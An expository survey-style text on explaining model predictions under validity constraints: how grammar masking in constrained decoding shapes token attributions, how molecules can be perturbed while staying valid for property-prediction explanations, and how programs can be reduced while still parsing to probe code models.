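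### Why the global quantity is expensive

For a complete output $y$, the terms for future validity cancel from one step to the next, apart from the first. The global log-probability of the whole output is therefore its unconstrained log-probability minus $\log h_0$, where $h_0$ is the chance that the model would produce a valid output with no mask at all. This leads to a useful formula for the gradient:

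$$\nabla_x \log G(y) = \nabla_x \log P(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim G}\big[\nabla_x \log P(y')\big]$$

Here $P$ is the model's distribution over whole outputs and $G$ is the same distribution conditioned on validity. So the global map of an output is its unconstrained map minus the average map of all valid outputs. The masked map in the previous section averaged comparisons between one token and its permitted alternatives, and the global map does the same for whole outputs.

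The average requires a sample of valid outputs. The most direct way to get one is to run the model without a mask and keep only the valid outputs, but Dang and colleagues point out that very few may satisfy a complex constraint. If one output in a thousand is valid, collecting 100 valid ones takes about 100,000 runs. Occlusion requires a new estimate for every part it removes, and a score for a single token requires estimates of $h$ before and after that token.

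Some estimates need less computation. Dang and colleagues train a *hidden Markov model*, a much simpler statistical model of sequences, to imitate the language model. They compute the chance of a valid finish exactly for the simpler model and use it as an approximation for the language model. On one graphics card, this made generation 3 to 10 times slower, depending on the size of the simpler model, while ordinary masking made it 1.08 times slower. Producing the training data took about two hours on the card, and training took up to three more.

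Özgü and colleagues use an even smaller model, SHIM, that predicts validity from the parser's current state, any half-finished word and the candidate token. It needs only 1,000 sample outputs per grammar and at most five minutes of training. But SHIM's inputs don't include the user's prompt, so its estimates can be good enough for sampling and still miss the prompt effects that an attribution is meant to find. In the JSON example, unless someone retrained SHIM for the shortened prompt, it would apply the same correction with or without the sentence about postcodes, so that sentence's score for the field name would be 0 instead of 0.83.

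### Arguments for and against each choice

Someone studying the model itself should explain an unconstrained quantity, because the grammar lies outside the network and local probabilities can hide whether the network has learned the format. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about training. It trains a model on its own grammar-valid outputs but scores them with unconstrained probabilities. The paper explains that renormalising can give a valid output a high probability even if the model reached it through tokens it would rarely choose, while unconstrained scores still reflect how unlikely those tokens were.

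The objection to unconstrained attribution is that it may compare the output with alternatives the grammar had ruled out. The score of 3.69 for "Reply in JSON." comes from comparing the brace with ordinary words that the system could not have written. Deleting that sentence would not change the brace. Low unconstrained probability is also weak evidence that an output is wrong. Tuccio and colleagues found that training with a reward for likelihood alone could produce worse results than no training, and they had to add a second reward for preserving the information in the input.

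Local probabilities are the natural choice for an audit, because the system drew its tokens from them. If a banking assistant called the wrong function, the investigator wants to know what raised the chance of that call under the mask in use. Dang and colleagues report that, to the best of their knowledge, the widely used tools Outlines and XGrammar and OpenAI's API all mask locally. Despite its name, their own "globally constrained decoding" method also applies a mask at each step and doesn't sample from the globally conditioned distribution. Its mask differs by ruling out tokens that can't lead to a valid finish within a fixed number of tokens.

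A weakness of local attributions is that they explain each token without accounting for what the mask will forbid later. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a programmer is writing a `matrix_rank` function with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library. The model has to complete the call `torch.` with a function that exists. PyTorch used to have `torch.matrix_rank`, but version 2.0 only has `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`.

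| Completion | Exists in version 2.0? | No mask | Masked at each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask allows `matrix` as the first token because some existing functions begin with it. After `matrix_`, the model assigns 99.59 per cent of its probability to `rank`, but the mask forbids that token. The system usually picks `power` instead, which produces `matrix_power`, a function that multiplies a matrix by itself.

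A local attribution for the token `matrix` would probably give high scores to the words in the prompt that mention rank. These scores would be correct, since those words did make `matrix` likely, but they would be misleading as an explanation of why the program calls `matrix_power`. An attribution for `power` would not help much either, because it would only explain a choice among the tokens the grammar still allowed, which together had less than half a per cent of the probability. The program calls `matrix_power` because of the two steps combined, and neither attribution covers both.

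Global probabilities suit this case because conditioning preserves the ratios between valid outputs. `linalg.matrix_rank` is 96 times as likely as `matrix_power` both without a mask and after conditioning, but only about a third as likely under local masking. Li and colleagues calculate that ruling out `matrix_rank` in advance would lower the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent. The global probability is the right one to explain if the question is which valid output the model favours and why.

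But if the system has already returned `matrix_power`, a global attribution explains the wrong event. It divides up the probability of an output that a globally conditioned system would almost never produce. That system is hypothetical, and usually someone has to approximate it before explaining it. Comparing the local and global scores for the same output can still be useful in an audit, because it separates the effect of the model's own probabilities from the side effects of masking one token at a time.

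### When the three agree, and what the valid mass adds

As with masked actions, the unconstrained and local maps usually match closely at a step where the valid mass is near 1. If the valid mass is near 1 at every step the model is likely to reach, the model almost always finishes validly, so $h$ is also near 1 and all three quantities agree. A model that has learned JSON thoroughly and is prompted to produce it may come close to this.

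The valid mass at one step doesn't determine whether the local and global probabilities agree. At the first step of the three-bit example, the valid mass is exactly 1, yet the probability of writing 1 is 1/2 locally and 1/3 globally. If the grammar requires an opening brace that a chat model would almost never write, the valid mass is close to 0, yet the local and global probabilities of the brace are both 1.

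Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that the logarithm of the inverse valid mass, $\log(1/Z)$, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the masked distribution from the unmasked one at that step. It is 0 when the mask removes nothing, 0.22 when the valid mass is 0.8 and 3.91 when it is 0.02. The values also add up over an output. If $Q(y)$ is the probability of the whole output under local masking, then

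$$\log Q(y) = \log P(y) + \sum_t \log\frac{1}{Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is the valid mass at step $t$. So local masking gives the biggest boost to outputs whose steps involved discarding the most probability. For `matrix_power` the sum is about 5.7, which corresponds to a boost by a factor of almost 300. For `linalg.matrix_rank` it is about 0.05.

The value $\log(1/Z)$, where $Z$ is the valid mass, is worth reporting beside any attribution under a mask. Renormalising makes the local probabilities add up to one whether the mask removed almost nothing or almost everything, so attribution maps from the two cases would look equally well founded. If one of them has a value of 5.7 beside it, the reader can see that the model had put nearly all its probability on tokens the mask removed. Reporting the value takes almost no extra computation, since the system has to compute $Z$ anyway.

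Part of this sum is simply the price of validity. Even the globally conditioned distribution differs from the unconstrained one, by exactly $\log(1/h_0)$. Rearranging an identity that Li and colleagues use to compare sampling methods gives the rest:

$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, G) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{1}{Z_t}\Big] - \log\frac{1}{h_0}$$

In the three-bit example, the average sum is 1.04 and the unavoidable part is 0.98, so masking locally instead of conditioning adds only 0.06. With an estimate of how often the model produces valid outputs without the constraint, one can therefore work out how much of the distortion comes from step-by-step masking.

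### How much does masking distort real outputs?

Several recent papers measure the distortion in real models, using outputs or accuracy rather than attributions. Their results show how far apart the three quantities can be, but not how much the resulting attribution maps would differ.

Özgü and colleagues measured the gap between masking and conditioning most directly. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 grammars for operations on binary numbers and on four SQL queries. For each grammar or query, they drew 1,000 outputs without a mask, kept the valid ones and compared the probabilities those outputs had under masking and under conditioning. The divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 for the binary-number grammars, with an average of about 0.16, and from 0.060 to 0.418 for SQL. One version of SHIM reduced the binary-number average to about 0.04 but widened the gap on one of the SQL queries.

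So the distortion is negligible for some grammars and considerable for others, even with the same model. These figures may also be too low, because the comparison covers only outputs that the model produced without a mask. It can miss probability that masking moves to outputs the model would hardly ever write, as happens with `matrix_power`.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy. When AdapTrack reaches a dead end, it goes back and reconsiders earlier tokens. It sets the probabilities so that the outputs it has explored keep their original ratios. The main test used 419 functions of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, that need a longer name in version 2 than in version 1. A second test used 1,000 real files from GitHub that call such functions. The table gives the percentage of function names that were correct on the first attempt, with version 2 installed.

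| Model | 419 functions: no mask | Masked | AdapTrack | GitHub files: no mask | Masked | AdapTrack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0 | 11.0 | 50.6 | 18.9 | 31.1 | 41.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.7 | 10.3 | 45.4 | 15.9 | 29.8 | 41.4 |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 11.9 | 21.2 | 60.9 | 19.6 | 34.4 | 46.8 |

Masking helped every model, and correcting the distortion helped further. The gain from correction was much larger than the gain from masking on the 419 functions, and slightly smaller on the GitHub files. For more than a third of the 419 functions, Qwen2.5 Coder could give the correct name under the constraint, but local masking prevented it from doing so.

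Both tests consist of functions whose names had changed, where this kind of trap is most likely. On two general sets of programming problems, where the constraint was a type checker, AdapTrack beat ordinary masking by only 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points on the first attempt. For everyday code, local and global probabilities may therefore often lead to similar programs, with large differences mainly where a familiar name is no longer valid.

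The results for SQL are in between. Dang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B turn 500 questions into queries. With ordinary masking and a single candidate, 59.8 per cent of the queries returned the right result. Sampling eight candidates in parallel and repeatedly reweighting them towards the globally conditioned distribution raised this to 67.2 per cent. Using their hidden Markov model to propose the tokens raised it to 69.1 per cent, but with a single candidate that method reached only 56.2 per cent, which is worse than ordinary masking.

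The tests also showed that masking does not always produce valid output. When the model had to write function calls in JSON within 128 tokens, about 5 per cent of the outputs from local masking failed to satisfy the constraint, even with 16 candidates. This can happen because the mask checks only that some valid ending exists, not that it fits within the token limit.

### Forced tokens still have consequences

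Reddy and colleagues study how masked outputs differ from unconstrained ones. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the answer in a JSON field. It wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. The total probability on tokens the grammar allowed was below 0.53 at every step and close to zero for the first few.

Reddy and colleagues also compared three conditions on 500 mathematics problems, using six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters: a plain prompt, a prompt that described the JSON format, and the same JSON prompt with a mask. Describing the format lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points. They attribute the mask's effect mainly to renormalising when the valid mass is low.

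Their remedy is to let the model write a free draft first and then produce the masked output with the draft in its context, which makes the required format much more likely. Average accuracy across the six models and four sets of problems rose from 32.9 to 43.5 per cent. The smallest model's accuracy on school-level arithmetic rose from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent.

The improvement is large, but it doesn't prove that low valid mass caused the errors. A draft also lets the model reason in ordinary language before it answers, which could help even if the valid mass stayed the same. The comparison with the unmasked prompt has a similar weakness, because without a mask the model could ignore the JSON format, reason freely and still get credit for the right answer.

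Switching to the global distribution would not necessarily solve the problem either. If every valid output begins with the same brace and field name, a globally conditioned system must also write them and continue from the same unusual beginning. The local and global attributions for these tokens are both zero, even though the tokens may affect everything that follows.

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this effect by changing a field name that the mask forced the model to write. The output always had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The reasoning field was named `steps` in one condition and "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps" in the other. The prompt and the rest of the format stayed the same.

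On school-level arithmetic problems, the longer name changed the accuracy of all seven models. The changes ranged from a drop of 12.05 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B (60.50 to 48.45 per cent) to a gain of 7.81 points for Qwen2.5-7B (81.27 to 89.08 per cent), and all seven 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude zero. On harder mathematics problems, only two of the seven intervals exclude zero, and both of those models got worse, one by 17.8 points.

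Some of the harm may have occurred because the prompt still called the field `steps` while the mask forced the longer name. When the prompt used the longer name as well, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.46 per cent, its best result. Le tested only one alternative wording, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other names.

These results mean that a forced token can have two very different scores. Its score as an output is zero under both the local and global quantities, because nothing in the prompt could have changed it, but as input it can affect later tokens as much as a sentence in the prompt. An attribution for the answer should therefore score the field names too, even though the grammar forces them.

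## How can a molecule be perturbed and stay a molecule?

One can replace part of the molecule with something else that fits, instead of deleting an atom or fading it out. Toluene, for example, is a benzene ring with a methyl group in place of one hydrogen. To find out how much the methyl group matters, one could replace it with hydrogen, which gives benzene, or with fluorine, which gives fluorobenzene. Both are ordinary laboratory chemicals, so both replacements are valid and plausible.

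Suppose we are explaining a model that perfectly predicts logP, a measure of how strongly a compound prefers an oily solvent to water. The methyl group's score is then toluene's logP, 2.73, minus the logP of the altered molecule. The table uses commonly cited measurements and adds chlorine as a third replacement.

| Replacement for the methyl group | Altered molecule | logP | Score of the methyl group |
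| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen | Benzene | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| Fluorine | Fluorobenzene | 2.27 | 0.46 |
| Chlorine | Chlorobenzene | 2.84 | −0.11 |

The model and the original molecule are the same in every row, yet the score changes size and even sign. The methyl group has importance only relative to what replaces it, so a score from a valid edit always depends on the replacement. Deletion also involves a replacement, because chemistry software fills the gap with hydrogen. Deleting toluene's methyl carbon therefore compares toluene with benzene, even though nobody chose benzene as the baseline.

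This need not be a defect. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites social science research that found people prefer explanations of why one thing happened instead of another. But it does mean a study should state its replacements. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose them.

### Editing a string that always decodes

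Many strings of SMILES symbols don't correspond to a valid molecule, so a random change to a valid string can easily make it invalid. *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* (2019) introduced the SELFIES notation, in which every string of symbols corresponds to a molecule. This guarantee covers the first two of the four levels of validity, and *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES) library* (2023) calls failures at these levels syntactic and semantic.

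*SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (2022) compares a SELFIES string to a small program that builds a molecule when run. The decoder reads the symbols in order and tracks how many bonds the latest atom can still form. If a symbol specifies an impossible bond, the decoder lowers its order. For example, the string `[C][=F]` specifies a double bond to fluorine, which can form only one bond, so the decoder makes a single bond and returns fluoromethane. If the latest atom has no bonds left, the decoder ignores the rest of the string.

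These rules guarantee a molecule, but they don't guarantee a small change. Diethyl ether is `[C][C][O][C][C]`. Deleting the oxygen symbol joins the two halves and gives butane, which is a more sensible comparison than the two separate ethanes that deletion from the graph produces. Changing the same symbol to `[F]` gives fluoroethane, because the decoder can't attach anything else to the fluorine. The molecule therefore also loses two carbons, so the difference in the model's output isn't the effect of the oxygen alone.

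STONED is an algorithm that explores the neighbourhood of a molecule by inserting, deleting and replacing SELFIES symbols at random. Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022), in *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*, used it to find *counterfactuals*, which are similar molecules that receive a different prediction. For a classifier $f$ and a molecule $x$, they look for the molecule $x'$ that solves

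$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

The distance $d$ is one minus the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of small structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. Their method, MMACE, works as follows:

1. Write the molecule as a SELFIES string. The same molecule has many such strings, and starting from several gives more varied edits.
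2. Generate 3,000 altered strings, each with at most two changed symbols.
3. Run the model on each altered molecule and keep those with a different prediction.
4. Group the remaining molecules by similarity, and return the one closest to the original from each group.

MMACE only needs the model's outputs, so it works for models without gradients. One test used a random forest that predicts whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain. For a molecule predicted not to pass, two of the three counterfactuals removed a carboxylic acid group, and the third changed it to an alcohol and added carbon chains. Wellawatte and colleagues conclude that the acid group explains the prediction, which is reasonable for this model and molecule because all three edits changed that group. In a second test, the model predicted solubility in water, a continuous value rather than a class, so they looked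 for molecules whose predicted solubility was higher or lower by one logarithmic unit, a factor of ten.

The results are molecules rather than scores. They show which changes are enough to alter a prediction, but a part that stays the same in every counterfactual could still matter.

Wellawatte and colleagues also acknowledge that a molecule can obey valence rules and still be unstable. Some of their edits produced positively charged carbon atoms or unusual rings, so they removed most charged atoms from the set of symbols and allowed only nine elements. As an alternative, they took similar molecules from PubChem, a public database of compounds. This gives more realistic comparisons, but a newly designed molecule may have few close relatives in the database.

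The choice of symbols also affects which edited molecules the original is compared with. *JANUS* (2021), which uses STONED to design molecules, found that the properties of randomly edited molecules depend on the version of the SELFIES alphabet. An average over random edits would therefore partly reflect the notation.

### Cutting off a fragment

A simpler approach is to cut off a piece and cap the open bond with hydrogen. *MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026) does this by cutting a single bond outside any ring and keeping one of the two pieces. The piece must then pass *sanitisation*, a step in the chemistry toolkit RDKit that checks valence, among other things. The method repeats the cut up to three times and keeps at most 100 candidates at each stage.

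MPGE searches these candidates for three kinds of explanation. The *factual* explanation is the smallest piece that keeps the prediction and at least 80 per cent of the model's confidence. The *counterfactual* changes the prediction with as few cuts as possible. The *exemplar* is the piece that differs most from the original molecule but keeps the prediction. The counterfactual and exemplar may remove at most 35 per cent of the non-hydrogen atoms.

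Toluene has only one bond that MPGE can cut. Cutting it gives benzene and methane, but every piece must contain at least two non-hydrogen atoms, so benzene is the only comparison. In diethyl ether, the method can't remove the oxygen alone because it joins the two halves, and removing it along with one half would exceed the 35 per cent limit. The only possible counterfactual or exemplar is ethyl methyl ether, which lacks one end carbon, so these explanations can't test the oxygen.

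Sarvmaili tested the fragment search on a neural network that predicts passage into the brain. The search found a factual explanation in 97.7 per cent of attempts and an exemplar in 96.4 per cent, but a counterfactual in only 27.4 per cent. The counterfactuals it found removed 3.2 non-hydrogen atoms on average. A separate version of MPGE, which removes edges from the graph with no chemical check, found counterfactuals in 54.6 per cent of attempts on the same dataset. The two versions make different kinds of edits and have different limits, so requiring valid molecules doesn't explain the whole gap. A failed search doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists. The fragment search can't add or replace atoms, for example, so it would never generate fluorobenzene.

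The unchecked version's higher success rate needs careful interpretation. In a small follow-up with 24 molecules and three trained networks, Sarvmaili removed every edge but kept the atoms' features. On the brain dataset, the networks still made the original prediction with at least 80 per cent of the original confidence in 48.6 per cent of cases. A tiny set of edges can therefore look sufficient because the atoms' features already provide most of the information the network needs.

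Sarvmaili also states the limits of the chemical check. Passing it shows that RDKit can represent the molecule and that its valences are consistent, but not that the molecule is plausible, that anyone could make it, or that its real properties differ from the original's. Sanitisation covers only the first two of the four levels of validity.

### Sampling the replacement

Another option, called *infill*, is to remove part of the molecule and let a generative model fill the gap. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) draws several replacements and compares the original prediction with the average prediction for the resulting molecules. This is the conditional calculation described earlier, with replacements drawn from a generator instead of the data.

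For toluene, the methyl group would score 0.32 if an infill model proposed hydrogen, fluorine and chlorine equally often, and 0.52 if it proposed hydrogen eight times in ten and each of the others once. The averaged score therefore still depends on the choice of replacement, which the infill model and its training data now determine.

Janisiów and colleagues tried two ways of replacing the removed atoms. CReM uses only fragments found next to the same arrangement of atoms in a database of known compounds, which makes the results easier to synthesise. It can't replace part of a ring, so if one ring atom scores highly, it has to replace the whole ring. DiffLinker generates the missing atoms in three dimensions. It can replace smaller parts, but sometimes produces molecules that are invalid or that chemists couldn't make.

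One experiment tested how well each method hides part of a molecule. It used pairs of molecules with a shared core and very different predicted solubilities, and masked everything outside the core. Perfect masking would make the two predictions equal, because only the core would affect them.

| Where the masked part joins the core | No masking | Features set to zero | CReM | Pairs CReM could fill |
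| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At one point | 2.81 | 2.08 | 1.68 | 88% |
| At several points | 2.52 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 53% |
| Either | 2.91 | 1.80 | 1.72 | 65% |

CReM hides more than zeroing, which leaves the bonds in place, but a large difference remains. Its advantage is also less certain than it appears from the averages, which cover only the pairs it could fill, while zeroing worked on every pair. If the pairs CReM failed on were easier or harder than the rest, the comparison isn't fair. The drop to 53 per cent shows that infill is least reliable for parts in the middle of a molecule, where deletion does the most damage.

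### Building new molecules from motifs

Some methods generate whole molecules to show what a classifier associates with a class. *MAGE* (Yu and Gao, 2024) builds them from motifs, fragments such as rings that recur in a dataset. It breaks the dataset's molecules into motifs and estimates how strongly each one is related to the class. It then trains a generator to assemble the most relevant motifs, using a tree of clusters like the one in Jin and colleagues' model. Because the motifs are already valid, the generator never has to construct a partial ring.

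Yu and Gao compared MAGE with two earlier methods on six molecular datasets. All of MAGE's molecules passed the chemical check. XGNN, which adds one atom at a time, had average pass rates between 30 and 81 per cent on five datasets and ran out of memory on the sixth. GNNInterpreter, which keeps its graphs realistic only by matching the dataset's average internal vector, had pass rates from 7 to 60 per cent.

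GNNInterpreter's results also show that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether its input is a possible molecule. For one class in a dataset about activity against HIV, only 8 per cent of GNNInterpreter's graphs were valid, yet the classifier gave them an average probability of 0.997 of belonging to the class. MAGE's molecules were valid and averaged 0.990. MAGE's scores are high partly because its last step selects the assembly that the classifier rates highest for the class.

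MAGE doesn't perturb a given molecule. It could show that a classifier associates methyl groups with a class, but not what the methyl group contributes to the prediction for toluene.

### Asking a language model for an edit

Language models have learned a lot of chemistry from text, so they might suggest realistic edits. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Large Language Models*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest which chemical groups would reverse a classifier's prediction for a molecule. A second network turned the suggestion and the original molecule into a new graph. The language model then used the new graph and the classifier's response to revise its suggestion.

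Papers on counterfactuals often use "validity" to mean that the prediction changed, whether or not the molecule could exist. He et al. report validity in this sense with and without an RDKit valence check, and the table gives the percentage of molecules for which each method succeeded.

| Dataset | Prediction changed | Changed, and passed the valence check | Best of four earlier methods, with the check |
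| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDS | 100 | 0.25 | 2.56 |
| Mutagenicity | 100 | 13.52 | 4.89 |
| BBBP (passage into the brain) | 100 | 38.25 | 9.56 |
| ClinTox (toxicity in clinical trials) | 100 | 30.86 | 1.33 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 100 | 3.70 | 0.00 |

The method always changed the prediction, but most of its graphs broke the rules of valence. These errors may come from the second network rather than the language model. The second network outputs a probability for every possible bond and keeps those above 0.5, and nothing in that step limits how many bonds an atom gets. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points on ClinTox.

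A graph can pass the check without being a single molecule. He and colleagues found that most of the acceptable graphs from CLEAR, the best earlier method on four of the datasets, were disconnected carbon atoms, each of which RDKit accepts as methane. Requiring each graph to be connected would have excluded them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models could suggest. A better test would let a model write each edited molecule directly and reject those that fail the check.

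### Fixed replacement rules and the SynFlowNet study

All the methods so far explain networks that make predictions about finished molecules. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam tried to explain a generator, SynFlowNet, which they had trained with QED as its reward. QED measures drug-likeness by combining several molecular properties into a score between 0 and 1. A S and colleagues chose to explain the Stop action because the whole molecule is present at that point.

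They first used integrated gradients to attribute the log-probability of Stop to the atoms' features. For each atom, they added up the absolute values of these attributions, so the result shows how strongly the atom affects stopping but not whether it makes stopping more or less likely. The paper doesn't specify whether the softmax came before or after masking, and this order can change the map.

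They then grouped the atoms into motifs. Atoms in the top quarter of scores counted as important, and groups of important atoms bonded to each other became candidate motifs, as did rings. Each motif's score was the sum of its atoms' scores, with a small bonus for rings, and the method selected the highest-scoring motifs that didn't overlap. Because the cutoff is a fixed fraction, every molecule has atoms that count as important, even if Stop hardly depends on any of them. Summing the scores also favours large motifs.

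A S and colleagues wrote six replacement rules to edit the motifs. One replaces a methyl group with fluorine, which would turn toluene into fluorobenzene. Others replace the oxygen of an ether with sulphur, chlorine with bromine, or an amide with an ester. A chemist can read such rules and judge whether each comparison makes sense. The program applied every rule that fitted a motif, sanitised the results with RDKit, and reported the edit with the best change in QED.

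In their two examples, which they describe as illustrative, QED rose by 0.015 and 0.051, effects they call small. They also noticed that motifs with higher scores tended to give larger changes, but they didn't compare them with edits to randomly chosen motifs. Without that comparison, the increases are weak evidence that the scores identify influential motifs, because the method reports only the best edit. Suppose three rules fit a motif, and each is equally likely to raise or lower QED, independently of the others. At least one edit would then raise QED for seven in eight motifs, even if the motifs were chosen at random.

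A larger problem is that RDKit computed QED directly from the edited molecules, without using SynFlowNet's policy. The scores determined where to edit, but any given edit would have changed QED by the same amount even if the policy had been untrained. The edits therefore test the reward function rather than the policy.

A higher reward doesn't necessarily make the policy more likely to stop, because the probability of Stop also depends on the flow to further molecules. If the reward and the onward flow are both 0.70, a perfectly trained GFlowNet stops half the time. An edit that raises the reward to 0.75 but the onward flow to 0.90 lowers the probability of stopping to 0.45.

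A test of the policy would run it on both molecules and measure

$$\Delta = \log \pi(\text{Stop} \mid m') - \log \pi(\text{Stop} \mid m)$$

where $m$ is the original molecule and $m'$ is the edited one. If the saliency map is right, edits to high-scoring motifs should usually change this quantity more than similar edits elsewhere. The edited molecule should also be one that SynFlowNet can reach. Replacing chlorine with bromine gives a valid molecule, but the catalogue may not contain the starting material needed to build it.

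Nobody can run this test on the network in the study, because its *checkpoint*, the file of trained weights, no longer exists. A S and colleagues say that retraining wouldn't reproduce the same weights and that they could not verify the two QED changes independently. They add that their maps cover only the final decision, so they don't show how earlier states influenced the choice of reactions. The same method could still be tested on a newly trained SynFlowNet.

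Only the internal vectors for 32,054 molecules survive from the original network, and the study analysed them in two other ways. One used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features responded almost exclusively to a single element, such as bromine. Removing one feature could change one property read from the vector far more than others, but the study never ran the generator with a feature removed. Most features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start.

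The other analysis used *probes*, simple models trained to predict a property of a molecule from SynFlowNet's internal vector for it. Probes predicted several properties well, but they did almost as well when A S and colleagues repeated the test on an untrained network with the same design and random weights. For QED, the probes explained 58.6 per cent of the variation with the trained network and 58.1 per cent with the untrained one. The largest gain from training on any property was 3.6 percentage points. Most of the information was therefore available from the description of the atoms and the design of the network, without training.

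This result applies to the probes, not the saliency maps. A probe tests whether information is present in the vectors, while a saliency map measures how the probability of Stop responds to the input. Training could change that response without making the information easier to read. Checking the maps would require comparing those from a trained network with those from an untrained one.

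## How can code be cut or filled in and still parse?

A program can be kept valid in the same two ways as a molecule. One can cut only where the grammar permits it, just as one cuts a molecule only at certain bonds, or fill the gap with code that fits. Research on cutting grew out of a technique for shortening bug reports.

### Delta debugging

Developers of the Mozilla browser used to receive long web pages that made the browser fail, and most of each page had nothing to do with the failure. *Delta debugging* shortens such a page by cutting pieces out for as long as the browser still fails. To explain a neural network, one replaces the page with a program and the failure with the network's prediction. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) presents a tool of this kind called SIVAND. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness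 via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, developed another in parallel. The search works as follows:

1. Split the program into pieces, starting with two.
2. Run the model on each piece alone. If one piece keeps the prediction, discard the rest and start again from that piece.
3. Otherwise, leave out one piece at a time. If what remains keeps the prediction, carry on from there.
4. If nothing works, double the number of pieces. Stop when the pieces can't get any smaller.

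Suppose a model names a method `addItem` only if the second and fourth of its four statements are present. The model doesn't give that name to either half of the method or to any single statement. The search can remove the first statement and then the third without changing the name. It can't remove either of the remaining two without changing it, so it returns both.

Such a result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any one of the remaining pieces changes the prediction. A smaller set may still exist, because the search doesn't try every combination. The number of runs can grow with the square of the program's length. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022), which proposes a faster way to shorten programs, reports that SIVAND takes hundreds of hours to process 10,000 functions.

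Delta debugging keeps or removes each token instead of scoring it, and its results can differ sharply from those of occlusion. Suppose either of two statements is enough for the model to choose `addItem`. Removing one leaves the other, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Delta debugging keeps one of them, and which one depends on the order of the cuts. A token can therefore be missing from the result even though the model uses it.

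The search checks only whether the predicted label stays the same, so it ignores changes in that label's probability. Rabin, Hussain and colleagues measured these changes in *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code* (2023) for seven combinations of task and model, with 1,000 programs each. In 46 to 96 per cent of the programs, at least one step changed the probability of the label by 0.1 or more. In one method, cutting the tokens `throw` and `new` lowered the probability of the name `addMember` from 0.86 to 0.75, but the search treated both tokens as irrelevant because the predicted name didn't change.

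### Cutting along the grammar

Cutting code at arbitrary tokens usually breaks the syntax, as all 12 single-token deletions from the `if` statement did. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) avoids this by using Perses, an existing tool for shortening programs. Perses parses the program into a tree and removes a branch only if the grammar allows it and the model's prediction stays the same. Removing one branch can make another removable, so Perses repeats the process until it can remove nothing more.

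One of their examples is `void f(int a, int b) { int temp = a; a = b; b = temp; }`, which a network called code2vec correctly names `swap`. A block in Java can contain any number of statements, so the grammar allows deleting any of these three. It doesn't allow deleting only the `a` in `a = b;`, because an assignment needs a target. Perses guarantees only the first of the four levels of validity, so the result always parses but may not compile. For example, deleting the first statement leaves `temp` undeclared.

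Rabin and colleagues compared Perses with SIVAND's token-by-token deletion on code2vec and code2seq, two related networks that predict a Java method's name from its body. They used 100 methods with common names, 100 with rare names, 100 short methods and 50 long ones. About 10 per cent of the programs that token deletion produced were valid, compared with all of those from Perses. On average, Perses removed 20 per cent more tokens than SIVAND, in 70 per cent fewer steps and half the time. These times exclude loading the network, which Perses had to do at every step and SIVAND only once.

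Both networks take paths through the syntax tree as input, and the token-by-token search backtracks when a cut makes the program invalid, so much of the harm from invalid programs was wasted time. Whether the two searches kept the same tokens matters more for an explanation.

The results from token deletion and Perses agreed only partly. For each of the ten most common method names, Rabin and colleagues listed the *key tokens*, those that remained in at least half of the shortened methods with that name. With each network and name counted separately, 52 tokens appear on both lists, 37 only on the token-deletion list, and 18 only on the Perses list. The table shows some of the lists for code2vec.

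| Method name | Only token deletion | Both | Only Perses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `init` | none | `void`, `throws`, `ServletException` | none |
| `main` | `throws` | `args`, `void`, `String`, `Exception` | `System` |
| `toString` | `if`, `toString` | `String`, `sb` | `Override`, `StringBuilder`, `return` |
| `hashCode` | `hashCode`, `0`, `null` | `int`, `result` | `Override`, `final`, `prime` |

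Some of these tokens may remain because the grammar requires them. A Java method must have a return type, so Perses can't remove `void` whether or not the network uses it. For code2seq, `void` is the only key token that Perses found for `init` and `setUp`. Rabin and colleagues interpret it as a feature the network learned, but a network that ignored return types would give the same result. Replacing `void` with another type would test whether the network uses it, since the altered method would still parse. A token like `return` can also remain because the network uses something else in the same statement.

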